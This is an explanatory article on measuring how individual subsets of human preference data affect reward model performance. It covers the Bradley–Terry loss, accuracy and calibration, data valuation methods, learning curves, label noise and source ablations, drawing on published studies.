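# How much individual subsets of human preference data contribute to reward model performance

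## What does it mean for part of the data to contribute to a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers of large language models train reward models on comparisons, in which people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The trained model can then score far more responses than people have time to read. The comparisons usually come from several sources. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million of them from more than 40 public sources, some labeled by people and some by AI systems, and kept 26 million for training. Some of the data in such a mixture may improve the reward model, some may have no effect, and some may make it worse. Telling these apart requires a definition of "contribute", which depends on how the training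 works.

### From comparisons to scores

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the preferred one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected these pairs for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Every two responses in a ranking form a pair, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. To build the reward model, OpenAI removed a language model's final layer, which normally predicts the next word, and trained the network to output a single score instead.

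Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It depends only on the margin, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other one. Writing $m$ for the margin, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is

$$p = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

and the loss for the pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is $-\ln p$.

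Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response a reward of 1.2 and the other 0.4. The margin is 0.8, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the margin would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

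The formula also shows how strongly a pair affects the model during training. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size $1 - p$, which is 0.31 for the pair above but only about 0.05 once the margin has grown to 3. A pair that the model already predicts well changes the model little, so the same pair can matter a lot early in training, or in a small dataset, and hardly at all later.

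Because only the margin enters the formula, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that a single score is therefore not a probability and should not be read as confidence that a response is correct. The Bradley–Terry model also makes strong assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, and it makes no difference who the annotator is. These assumptions often fail in practice. The last one matters most here, since one obvious way to divide the data is by annotator.

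*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several uses of reward models. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm trains the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses to a prompt and to filter training data.

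### Accuracy, loss and calibration

The simplest measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100% because people disagree about which response is better. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling between 60% and 70% for older test sets built from human preferences. On such test sets, the entire training set can improve accuracy over guessing by at most 10 to 20 percentage points.

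Public benchmarks avoid part of this problem by using responses whose relative quality people can check. RewardBench pairs a better response with a worse one for each prompt, covering chat, safety and reasoning. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must score the one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and whether length and formatting affect its scores.

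Accuracy ignores the size of the difference between two rewards, as an example from RM-Bench shows. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Accuracy counts the comparison with the short wrong sentence as a success and the comparison with the long one as a failure. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model's predicted probabilities that the correct sentence is preferred are 0.50 and 0.46, both close to chance.

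The average loss on held-out pairs does reflect this closeness, since the success has a loss of 0.69 and the failure has a loss of 0.79. It also grows quickly with confident mistakes, as a margin of −5 gives a loss of about 5. Accuracy is easier to interpret, but it changes only when a margin crosses zero, so it can stay the same when a small change in the model shifts many margins slightly.

The average margin is a risky substitute for the loss because it can improve while the loss gets worse. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models further on the pairs that a gradient-based estimate had ranked as most helpful. The loss on held-out pairs fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. This can happen because the loss flattens as the margin grows. Raising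 one pair's margin from 4 to 8 lowers its loss by less than 0.02, while reducing another pair's margin from 1 to 0 raises its loss by 0.38. Together, these changes increase both the average margin and the average loss. Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as overfitting to a narrow group of pairs.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated reward model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, people choose that response about 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. After the predictions are sorted into bins, this error is the average gap between the mean predicted probability and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin.

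A reward model's calibration can change while its accuracy stays the same. Doubling every score leaves each pair in the same order, but it raises the predicted probability in the worked example from 0.69 to 0.83. If 0.69 was about right, the model is now overconfident. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between accuracy and calibration on RewardBench 2, weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. A subset of the data could still improve one measure and worsen the other, so a claim about its contribution is incomplete without the measure used.

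### The implicit reward

Several studies of data value use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their derivation starts from the reinforcement learning problem above, where the aim is to maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model. For any reward function $r$, the best language model $\pi$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the margin because both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can train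 the language model itself. The implicit reward of a response is then $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowered that of the other by 3 has an implicit margin of 0.8, the same as in the worked example. It is less clear how well findings about implicit rewards carry over to separate reward models. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models did poorly on popular preference test sets, but Liu and colleagues found that they did better on RM-Bench than reward models trained as classifiers.

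### Which parts of the data?

The largest parts that people ask about are whole datasets, or blocks of pairs labelled by the same method. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses three such blocks from Arena, a platform where users compare AI responses: 155,577 human preferences, 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, and a copy of the human block in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred responses. Below, "source" means any block with a common origin.

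Preference data can also be divided by annotator group or topic. HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA built from the judgements of more than 6,400 annotators, has 40,476 samples: 18,638 on general tasks, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in languages other than English and 4,918 on science and mathematics. These subsets differ in more than topic. One company supplied the annotators for the multilingual part and another supplied the rest. The multilingual annotators most often judged two responses to be about equal, whereas the others tended to call one clearly better. Wang and colleagues could not say whether this was because of how the company trained its annotators or because the prompts were easier. Removing the multilingual part removes its languages, annotators and prompts together, so the effect on the reward model cannot be traced to any one of them.

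A subset can also consist of pairs of a certain kind, regardless of source, such as pairs with a strong preference or pairs in which the annotator chose the longer response. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave each of 15,000 training pairs its own value to find those whose labels favoured length or flattery over quality.

The smallest subset is a single pair of responses, though it is not always a natural one. When 36 pairs come from one ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, and much of the information in any one pair can be inferred from the other 35. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs as if they were independent. They got better results by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

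### Utility, and four questions about a subset

Subsets can be compared by their utility. The utility $v(S)$ of a subset $S$ is the measured performance of a reward model trained on $S$, for example its pairwise accuracy. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) gives this as the standard convention in research on data value. If the measure is loss, the utility is the negative loss, so that higher is better.

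The short notation omits several choices that affect the value of data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, argue that data has value only relative to a training algorithm, a performance measure and the rest of the training data. For reward models, the value also depends on the evaluation pairs. Careful studies compute the value of training data against a target set, then judge the outcome on a separate test set that played no part in choosing the data. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues used 3,000 expert-level pairs as the target set and 547 as the test set. Two training runs on identical data with different random seeds also give slightly different models, and this retraining noise limits how small an effect anyone can detect. Finally, utility here measures only the performance of the reward model, not that of a language model trained with it. Malik and colleagues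 found that the reward model with the highest benchmark score does not necessarily produce the best language model in reinforcement learning, where much depends on whether the two models were built from the same base model.

The question "How much does a subset $A$ of the full training data $D$ contribute?" can mean any of four things.

The contribution of a subset $A$ can mean the performance lost when $A$ is removed from the full dataset $D$ and everything else stays the same, $v(D) - v(D \setminus A)$. Retraining without the subset is called an ablation, and when $A$ is one pair or one source, the difference is called the leave-one-out effect. This is the natural quantity to use when deciding whether to drop a dataset. Measuring it for one subset takes two training runs, but measuring it for every pair in a set of 5,000 would take 5,001.

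Contribution can mean how much $A$ raises utility on its own, $v(A) - v(\varnothing)$, where $v(\varnothing)$ is the utility with no preference data. The subtraction matters because the starting point is not zero. Guessing gives 50% pairwise accuracy, so a reward model with 60% accuracy has gained only ten points. This measure would suit a developer who can afford just one dataset.

The contribution of $A$ can mean the average gain from adding it to many different collections $S$ of the other data, where each gain is $v(S \cup A) - v(S)$. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the best-known rule for weighting these gains. People use it to divide credit or payment among suppliers of data because it does not depend on the order in which the suppliers are added. Calculating it exactly requires the utility of every combination of sources, which is 1,024 combinations for ten sources.

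Finally, the contribution of $A$ can mean how much the utility changes when the weight of $A$ changes slightly. If we multiply the loss of each pair in $A$ by a weight $w$, then $w = 1$ is ordinary training and $w = 0$ removes $A$. The contribution is the slope of the utility at $w = 1$. Influence functions estimate this slope from gradients, without retraining, and use it to predict the effect of removing $A$. The prediction is exact only if the utility is linear in $w$ between 0 and 1. The slope also requires a smooth measure of utility, and pairwise accuracy changes in jumps, so these studies generally use the loss instead. Using the loss can reverse the sign of a contribution. For Min and colleagues, a pair with positive influence raises the loss on the target set, so it is harmful.

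The four quantities can differ in size and even in sign for the same subset, because each measures $A$ against a different baseline: all the other data, none of it, many mixtures of it, or the full dataset with $A$ still in place.

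## How much is lost when a random part of the data is withheld or mislabelled?

Withholding a subset of 20,000 pairs from a reward model removes whatever was special about those pairs and also leaves the model with less training data. To separate the two effects, a developer can withhold a random 20,000 pairs instead and compare the results. If accuracy falls by half a point in both cases, the subset contributed no more than a random one of the same size. Similarly, before blaming a source for its careless annotations, it helps to know how much harm the same number of random errors would do.

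### Learning curves

A learning curve plots utility against the number of training pairs. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured learning curves for four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs each: HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant; UltraFeedback, whose responses and preferences both come from AI systems; LMSYS, which contains votes from the Arena platform; and SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. They built reward models from four base models that are now old and have 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

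Accuracy rose most steeply with added data on SafeRLHF, where each doubling raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 2.4 to 4.7% on average, depending on the base model. For comparison, Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 1.1% per doubling for a dataset of summaries, up to about 65,000 pairs. These figures also show how much accuracy falls when a random half of the data is withheld. The loss was smaller for the larger models, which gained less from each doubling on all four datasets.

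The datasets also differed in how much of their data was redundant. Reward models needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF. Dataset size does not explain the difference, since LMSYS is about as large as SafeRLHF, but accuracy levelled off sooner on LMSYS.

A result of "95% of final accuracy" understates the loss, because guessing between two responses is already right 50% of the time. If the final accuracy is 70%, then 95% of it is 66.5%. That is a loss of 3.5 of the 20 points that training on the full data adds over guessing, or more than a sixth.

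On RewardBench, which tests reward models on material unlike their training data, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The source of the preference pairs mattered more than their number. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The best dataset also depended on the task. HH-RLHF was best for reasoning at every size, while SafeRLHF was best for safety and UltraFeedback for chat. Withholding a random part of a dataset can therefore clearly lower the score on one test while barely changing it on another.

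Results from 2026 fit the general picture that more data keeps helping, but by less and less. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models without preference pairs, using 186,000 responses from real chat logs and an AI system that graded how satisfied each user's next message seemed. Accuracy on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, an outside benchmark, generally rose with the amount of data, and at any given amount it was higher when the data came from more users. The base models, the loss and the kind of feedback all differ from those of the 2024 study, so it is hard to say which of them explains the different result.

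*FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues, 2026) covers a much narrower task, designing floor plans for apartment buildings. Architects ranked and corrected plans that a small language model had generated. The researchers then repeated all of the later training, including the reward model, on the first 1,500 examples of feedback, the first 3,000 and so on up to 9,000, with three random seeds each time. Results improved with diminishing returns overall, but the largest gains came at 3,000 and 9,000 examples. The unexpected gain at 9,000 may be due to the order of collection, because the model improved between rounds of feedback and the last examples therefore concern better floor plans than the first. The researchers acknowledge that this mixes the amount of data with the stage of collection. They also scored the finished floor plans rather than the reward model, so the results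 show the effect of more feedback on the whole system.

### A formula for diminishing returns

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an explanation for why the gains shrink. They too measure how much the true reward of a language model's responses rises when the model is optimised against a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons. Their theory treats each possible response as having a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, the data can at most identify the best of those $2M$. The best of $n$ random draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average. This grows very slowly with $n$, so doubling the data, and with it the number of candidates, makes the best candidate only slightly better.

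The full bound on the gain is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ limits how far the language model may drift from its starting point and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $K$ is the smaller of the two terms, the bound does not depend on the amount of data at all, and a developer could withhold some of it without lowering the bound.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm of $M$ fitted the results with an $R^2$ between 97% and 99%, better than a straight line or a plain square root. The labels came from a reward model with 70 billion parameters rather than people, so the experiment leaves out much of the disagreement in human data.

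If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, withholding a random half of 300,000 comparisons reduces it by about 3%, and withholding nine tenths reduces it by about 10%. These figures assume every comparison is relevant to every prompt. If each comparison helps only with its own prompt, so that $p$ is one in a thousand, the reductions are about 6% and 23%. In either case, removing a random tenth of a large dataset should have an effect too small to see in a single pair of training runs.

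How many pairs can be withheld without lowering performance may also depend on the loss used in training. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on the strength of each preference as well as its direction, using signals such as how quickly the annotator decided. In simulations with artificial response times, this method needed only 61 to 83% of the pairs to match the Bradley–Terry model's final performance. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage.

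### Why flipped labels do so little harm

Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in randomly chosen training pairs. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, depending on the dataset and the base model. Shen and colleagues call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant".

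The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this. Suppose that people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and that each label is then flipped with probability $e$. A label can favour A in two ways. Either the annotator chose A and the label survived, which has probability $(1-e)p$, or the annotator chose B and the label was flipped, which has probability $e(1-p)$. The probability that the final label favours A is therefore

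$$p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second form shows that flipping labels multiplies every probability's distance from one half by $1-2e$. With $e = 0.3$ the factor is 0.4, so a preference of 0.8 becomes 0.62. A reward model that learns 0.62 still gives A the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. No preference reverses as long as $e$ is below one half.

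The noise still does harm, because a weaker signal takes more data to detect. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves the signal 0.4 times as strong. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the weaker signal takes about $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$ times as many labels. By this estimate, flipping 30% of the labels is about as bad as discarding 84% of the pairs at random, and somewhat worse for pairs with a strong preference. If the dataset's learning curve is flat, this reduces performance only slightly.

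Accuracy on HH-RLHF fell further than this estimate suggests, even though its curve is flat. The remaining 16% of the pairs should have been enough for roughly 95% of the final accuracy, but the four base models kept only 79 to 93% with flipped labels. One likely reason is that a large network can memorise individual wrong labels, which the estimate ignores. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters did worst, keeping 78.9% of its peak accuracy. If that peak was 65%, its accuracy fell to 51%, which is hardly better than guessing.

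This applies only to errors that are equally likely on every pair. If annotators consistently pick the longer response, they will mislabel the same kinds of pair more than half the time, and more data from the same annotators will reinforce the mistake. A few such errors can matter a great deal. Peng and colleagues corrected just 572 labels that had penalised justified refusals, and this had a large effect on their model's safety results.

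### Half random is not half flipped

Studies of label noise either flip labels or replace them with random ones, and the two are easy to confuse. Flipping a label makes it wrong, but replacing it with a random choice between the two responses makes it wrong only half the time, so randomising half of all labels flips only a quarter of them. Flipping a random half of the labels is equivalent to randomising all of them, and leaves no information about what people prefer.

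In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced labels at random in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 8,700 training pairs in which annotators graded each preference on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They trained the reward model to predict the level as well as the winner. Each replacement label was equally likely to be any of the seven levels. If the original label favoured one response, the new label favours the same response with probability 3/7, favours the other with probability 3/7, and is a tie with probability 1/7. The table gives the resulting shares and the average accuracy on the two benchmarks.

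| Labels replaced | Point the right way | Point the wrong way | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 86% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 71% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 57% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Replacing half the labels with random ones still leaves more than three right labels for every wrong one, and the reward model keeps about three quarters of its advantage over guessing on RewardBench. Replacing three quarters of them leaves nearly twice as many right labels as wrong ones. Right and wrong labels balance only when every label is random, and accuracy then drops to about chance.

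The same researchers also tested a milder error, moving labels up or down by one level. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 whether they moved a quarter of the labels or all of them. This is unsurprising, because a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. The result is more useful as a measure of retraining noise. If these shifts are harmless, retraining alone can change accuracy by nearly four points, which is about the size of the drop from 0.843 to 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random. Scores for single categories vary even more. For example, reasoning accuracy was 0.619 with half the labels random and 0.668 with all of them random.

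Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, flipped labels instead. Their Bradley–Terry reward model lost some of its peak accuracy on RewardBench when 10% and 20% of labels were flipped, and fell to chance at 50%. They attribute the fall to chance to an objective that must fit contradictory labels, and conclude that scalar reward models are highly vulnerable to bad data. But at a 50% flip rate ($e = 0.5$), the factor $1-2e$ is zero, so every preference probability becomes one half. No method could learn people's preferences from such labels, so this result is little evidence of how the Bradley–Terry model performs under realistic noise.

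A second model in the same study, a language model that reads both responses and names the better one, failed in the same way. Its accuracy was 81.4% before this stage of training and rose to about 87% both with clean labels and with 20% flipped. With 50% flipped, the labels carried no information, and the model lost the ability it had started with. Its accuracy fell to 53% within 32 training steps and ended at 49.9%.

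PaTaRM, the method Jian and colleagues propose, scores each response several times against written criteria. With 50% of the labels flipped, its performance dropped at first and then partly recovered. Since the labels contained no information, the recovery must come from what the model had learned earlier, which Jian and colleagues give as part of their explanation. This helps when labels are very bad, but it is different from learning preferences from noisy data.

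### What accuracy hides

A model can keep its accuracy under label noise while its probabilities get worse. If people prefer response A in a pair 80% of the time, a model that gives A a probability of 0.8 and one that gives it 0.62 both choose A, so both agree with people 80% of the time. But the first model has an average loss of 0.50 on such pairs, and the second has 0.58. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities on RewardBench moved closer to one half.

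Surprisingly, calibration seemed to improve. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, the expected calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped, probably because the original model was overconfident on RewardBench and the noise happened to reduce that overconfidence. A reward model can have a low calibration error without being informative. Shen and colleagues test each pair in both orders, so the first response is better exactly half the time. A model that always predicts 0.5 would therefore have a calibration error of zero, even though it can't distinguish better responses from worse ones.

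Calibration errors from different studies are also hard to compare. Peng and colleagues report 2.76% for WildReward and 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model, but they first used half of the test pairs to rescale each model's margins so that the probabilities fit better. Rescaling removes general overconfidence, which probably accounts for much of the 0.183 error that Shen and colleagues measured without rescaling.

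Accuracy also doesn't measure how large each mistake is. Afsharrad and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and their own model on the original HelpSteer2 labels. On RewardBench, the Bradley–Terry model made 433 mistakes and theirs made 282. When the Bradley–Terry model was wrong, it scored the worse response 3.8 higher on average, which amounts to 98% confidence in the wrong answer, and in some cases the gap reached 20. The average gap for their model was 0.5. Part of the difference in gaps may arise because the two losses put rewards on different scales.

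## What happens when one source or one group of annotators is removed?

Removing a random tenth of a large preference dataset should hardly change the reward model, but removing a tenth that all comes from one source could change it more, because the model may learn something from those pairs that it can't learn from the rest of the data, or may learn something wrong from them. The most direct test is an ablation, which compares reward models trained with and without the source. The two models will also differ in other ways, which a good ablation has to account for.

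### How to design an ablation

Suppose that removing a source of 20,000 pairs from a dataset of 100,000 lowers accuracy by one point. Part of that loss may be due to the smaller dataset, and removing 20,000 random pairs instead, as described earlier, shows how much. A developer with spare data can also replace the source with 20,000 pairs from elsewhere. The dataset then stays the same size, so any remaining loss means the source was better than its replacement. Plain removal is still the right test for someone deciding whether to drop a data supplier, since the dataset would shrink, but a size-matched test is needed to show that the supplier's pairs are better than other pairs.

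Removing a source also shortens training. If the model is updated after every 128 pairs, one pass over 100,000 pairs makes 781 updates, while one pass over 80,000 makes 625. The model trained without the source may score worse only because it received fewer updates. Giving both models the same number of updates rules this out, but it requires repeating some pairs from the smaller dataset, which can cause overfitting. The safest choice is to run the ablation both ways. If the results agree, training length is not the cause.

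Retraining noise calls for several random seeds. If the accuracy of repeated runs has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between the average of $n$ runs with the source and the average of $n$ runs without it has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

When $s$ is half a point, two single runs can differ by 1.4 points (two standard deviations of the difference) by chance. Averaging five runs of each kind reduces this to about 0.6. Few of the experiments below report repeated runs, so small differences in their results are hard to interpret.

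The removed source should also share no prompts with the test set. If they overlap, the model may score worse without the source only because it was not trained on the test prompts, in which case the drop would not appear on new prompts.

### Human labels and AI labels

In *CHEEMS*, a study of Chinese preference data, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) collected 37,618 human comparisons of responses to 3,260 prompts, and 332,370 comparisons by GPT-4o on 27,861 prompts. They trained reward models with 72 billion parameters on each part separately and on several variants. Length balancing equalizes the number of pairs won by the longer and by the shorter response. The filter discards inconsistent GPT-4o labels using a reward model trained on the human labels. They tested the models on RewardBench, which is in English, and on 1,146 Chinese prompts from public datasets and 1,346 instructions from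 real users, both with human comparisons of five responses to each prompt. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Training data | RewardBench | Public Chinese prompts | Real user instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 89.7 | 85.2 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o labels | 82.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o labels, length-balanced | 86.5 | 79.0 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered | 90.9 | 83.7 | 82.1 |
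| GPT-4o labels, length-balanced and filtered | 91.7 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| Human labels plus the row above | 91.9 | 85.7 | 83.2 |

The smaller, human-labeled part won by about eight points on both Chinese test sets, so the nearly ninefold difference in size strengthens the result rather than confounding it. Annotators produced the human labels and the test labels by the same procedure, which gave the human part an advantage on those sets but can't explain its 7.5-point lead on RewardBench. Wen and colleagues describe the human part as weak on RewardBench, probably because it is small, but their figures support this only in comparison with the filtered GPT-4o labels.

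The last row allows a leave-one-out calculation. Removing the GPT-4o labels from the full mixture lowers scores by 0.5 and 0.9 points on the Chinese tests and 2.2 on RewardBench. Removing the human labels lowers them by 2.0, 0.6 and 0.2. Both sets of drops are small, but the second understates the human labels' contribution, because a model trained on human labels selected the remaining GPT-4o labels. If the GPT-4o labels are only balanced for length, without that filter, the drops grow to 6.7, 6.4 and 5.4 points. Most of the human labels' contribution therefore came through the filter, which an ablation that only deletes human pairs from the final dataset does not measure.

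Human-labelled data doesn't always produce the better reward model. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found that a base model of two billion parameters did better when trained on 20,000 human-annotated samples from HelpSteer2 than on 240,000 GPT-labelled samples from UltraFeedback. Wen and colleagues trained a larger base model on the same two datasets and got the opposite result on their Chinese tests, where training on UltraFeedback gave scores of 76.8% and 74.8%, against 71.3% and 73.6% for HelpSteer2. The two studies used different languages, base models and tests. The two datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in scores is due to who labelled them.

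### When a small removal has a large effect

Peng and colleagues tested the effect of much smaller parts of the data behind WildReward, a reward model that learns from users' next messages in real chats. In one test, they removed about 12,310 responses that they had counted as successes despite a neutral reply, because the same user gave positive feedback on a similar topic within two turns. In the other, they restored the original, wrong labels of 572 justified refusals. They retrained the four-billion-parameter model each time, keeping all other settings the same. The table shows percent accuracy on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, with separate columns for prompts that a model should refuse and harmless prompts that it should answer.

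| Training data | Chat | Math | Code | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.3 | 75.6 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without the neutral replies | 77.3 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Without the corrections | 80.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without either | 77.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 39.7 | 95.5 |

The corrections affect only 0.3% of the data, but removing them lowers accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal by 62 points, far more than retraining noise could plausibly explain. It also raises accuracy on harmless prompts by 25 points, because the reward model then mostly scores answers above refusals, whether or not the request is harmful. Average accuracy across the two kinds of prompt is 81% with the corrections and 63% without them, so the corrections made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as more likely to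 favour refusals. A developer who looked only at harmless prompts would conclude that the corrections had made the model worse.

Removing the neutral replies lowers accuracy on refusals by 22 points when the corrections are present, but raises it by 11 points when they are absent. Each row comes from a single run, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain, but the reversal shows that a leave-one-out effect holds only for the data that remained. The changes in chat, math and code are at most three points and could be noise. Peng and colleagues did not remove a random 12,310 responses for comparison, but that number is less than 7% of the data, so the smaller dataset can hardly explain the 22-point drop.

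### Does a selected part beat the whole?

If a source can make a reward model worse, a smaller dataset may work better than a larger one. The best-known early example is *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which compared reward models trained on about 80,000 selected pairs, the 378,000 pairs they were selected from, and another group's mixture of 700,000. The average RewardBench scores were, in that order, 92.5, 91.8 and 86.9 for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, and 93.8, 92.6 and 88.1 for models built on Gemma 2 27B.

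The mixture of 700,000 comes from different sources, so its low score is weak evidence about the effect of size. The comparison with 378,000 pairs does measure the effect of removing data. Discarding almost 300,000 of them raised the two models' scores by 0.7 and 1.2 points. Most of the gain came from Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with deceptive wrong responses, where the scores rose by 2.8 and 3.9 points. The smaller model's safety and reasoning scores fell slightly.

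Selection also reduced the share of synthetic pairs from a collection called Magpie, from 93% of the larger dataset to 73% of the smaller one, and so raised the combined share of the other three sources from 7% to 27%. One of these, OffsetBias, contains rejected responses that look well written but have specific errors, much like the wrong responses in Chat Hard. The improvement may be due to the larger share of OffsetBias as much as to the removal of bad Magpie pairs. Training minimises the average loss, so removing pairs from one source gives the others more weight.

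Differences in training length may also affect the comparison. The 2024 paper reports equal numbers of updates for all three datasets. But at its stated batch size of 128, two passes over 80,000 pairs take about 1,300 updates, while two passes over 378,000 take about 5,900. Unless the batch sizes differed, at most the two larger datasets had equal numbers of updates. The experiment also included no model trained on 80,000 random pairs from the 378,000, so it doesn't show whether careful selection mattered. Liu and colleagues later removed about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench, and the scores rose by about half a point, a change small enough to be noise.

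*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a test with the missing control, a random sample of the same size. Selene Mini is a language model that judges responses and writes a critique with each verdict. While choosing its training data, the developers used a reward model to score the examples in some large datasets. They then compared training on, for instance, the 20,000 examples the reward model selected from a dataset with training on 20,000 random examples from the same dataset. The selected examples worked much better for some datasets and only slightly better for others, so the developers decided separately for each dataset whether to filter it. Because the two sets have the same size and source, the difference must come from the selection or from noise. However, the developers tested each dataset alone, and a filter that helps there may matter less once 15 other datasets are in the mixture.

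In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of curation (checking, filtering and relabelling pairs) on an early version of their dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on their initial model, whereas adding curated pairs kept raising the score. Restoring pairs that curation had discarded, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, also helped. Swapping would not help if the pairs carried no information, so many of them must have had the wrong label.

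Liu and colleagues tested the steps of curation separately in a smaller experiment. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the average score over several benchmarks by 0.1 points, which they consider possible noise. Filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the AI judges similar pairs with human labels added 0.9 points to the gain from AI judges alone. The filtered datasets were smaller than the unfiltered one, so more data can't explain their better results.

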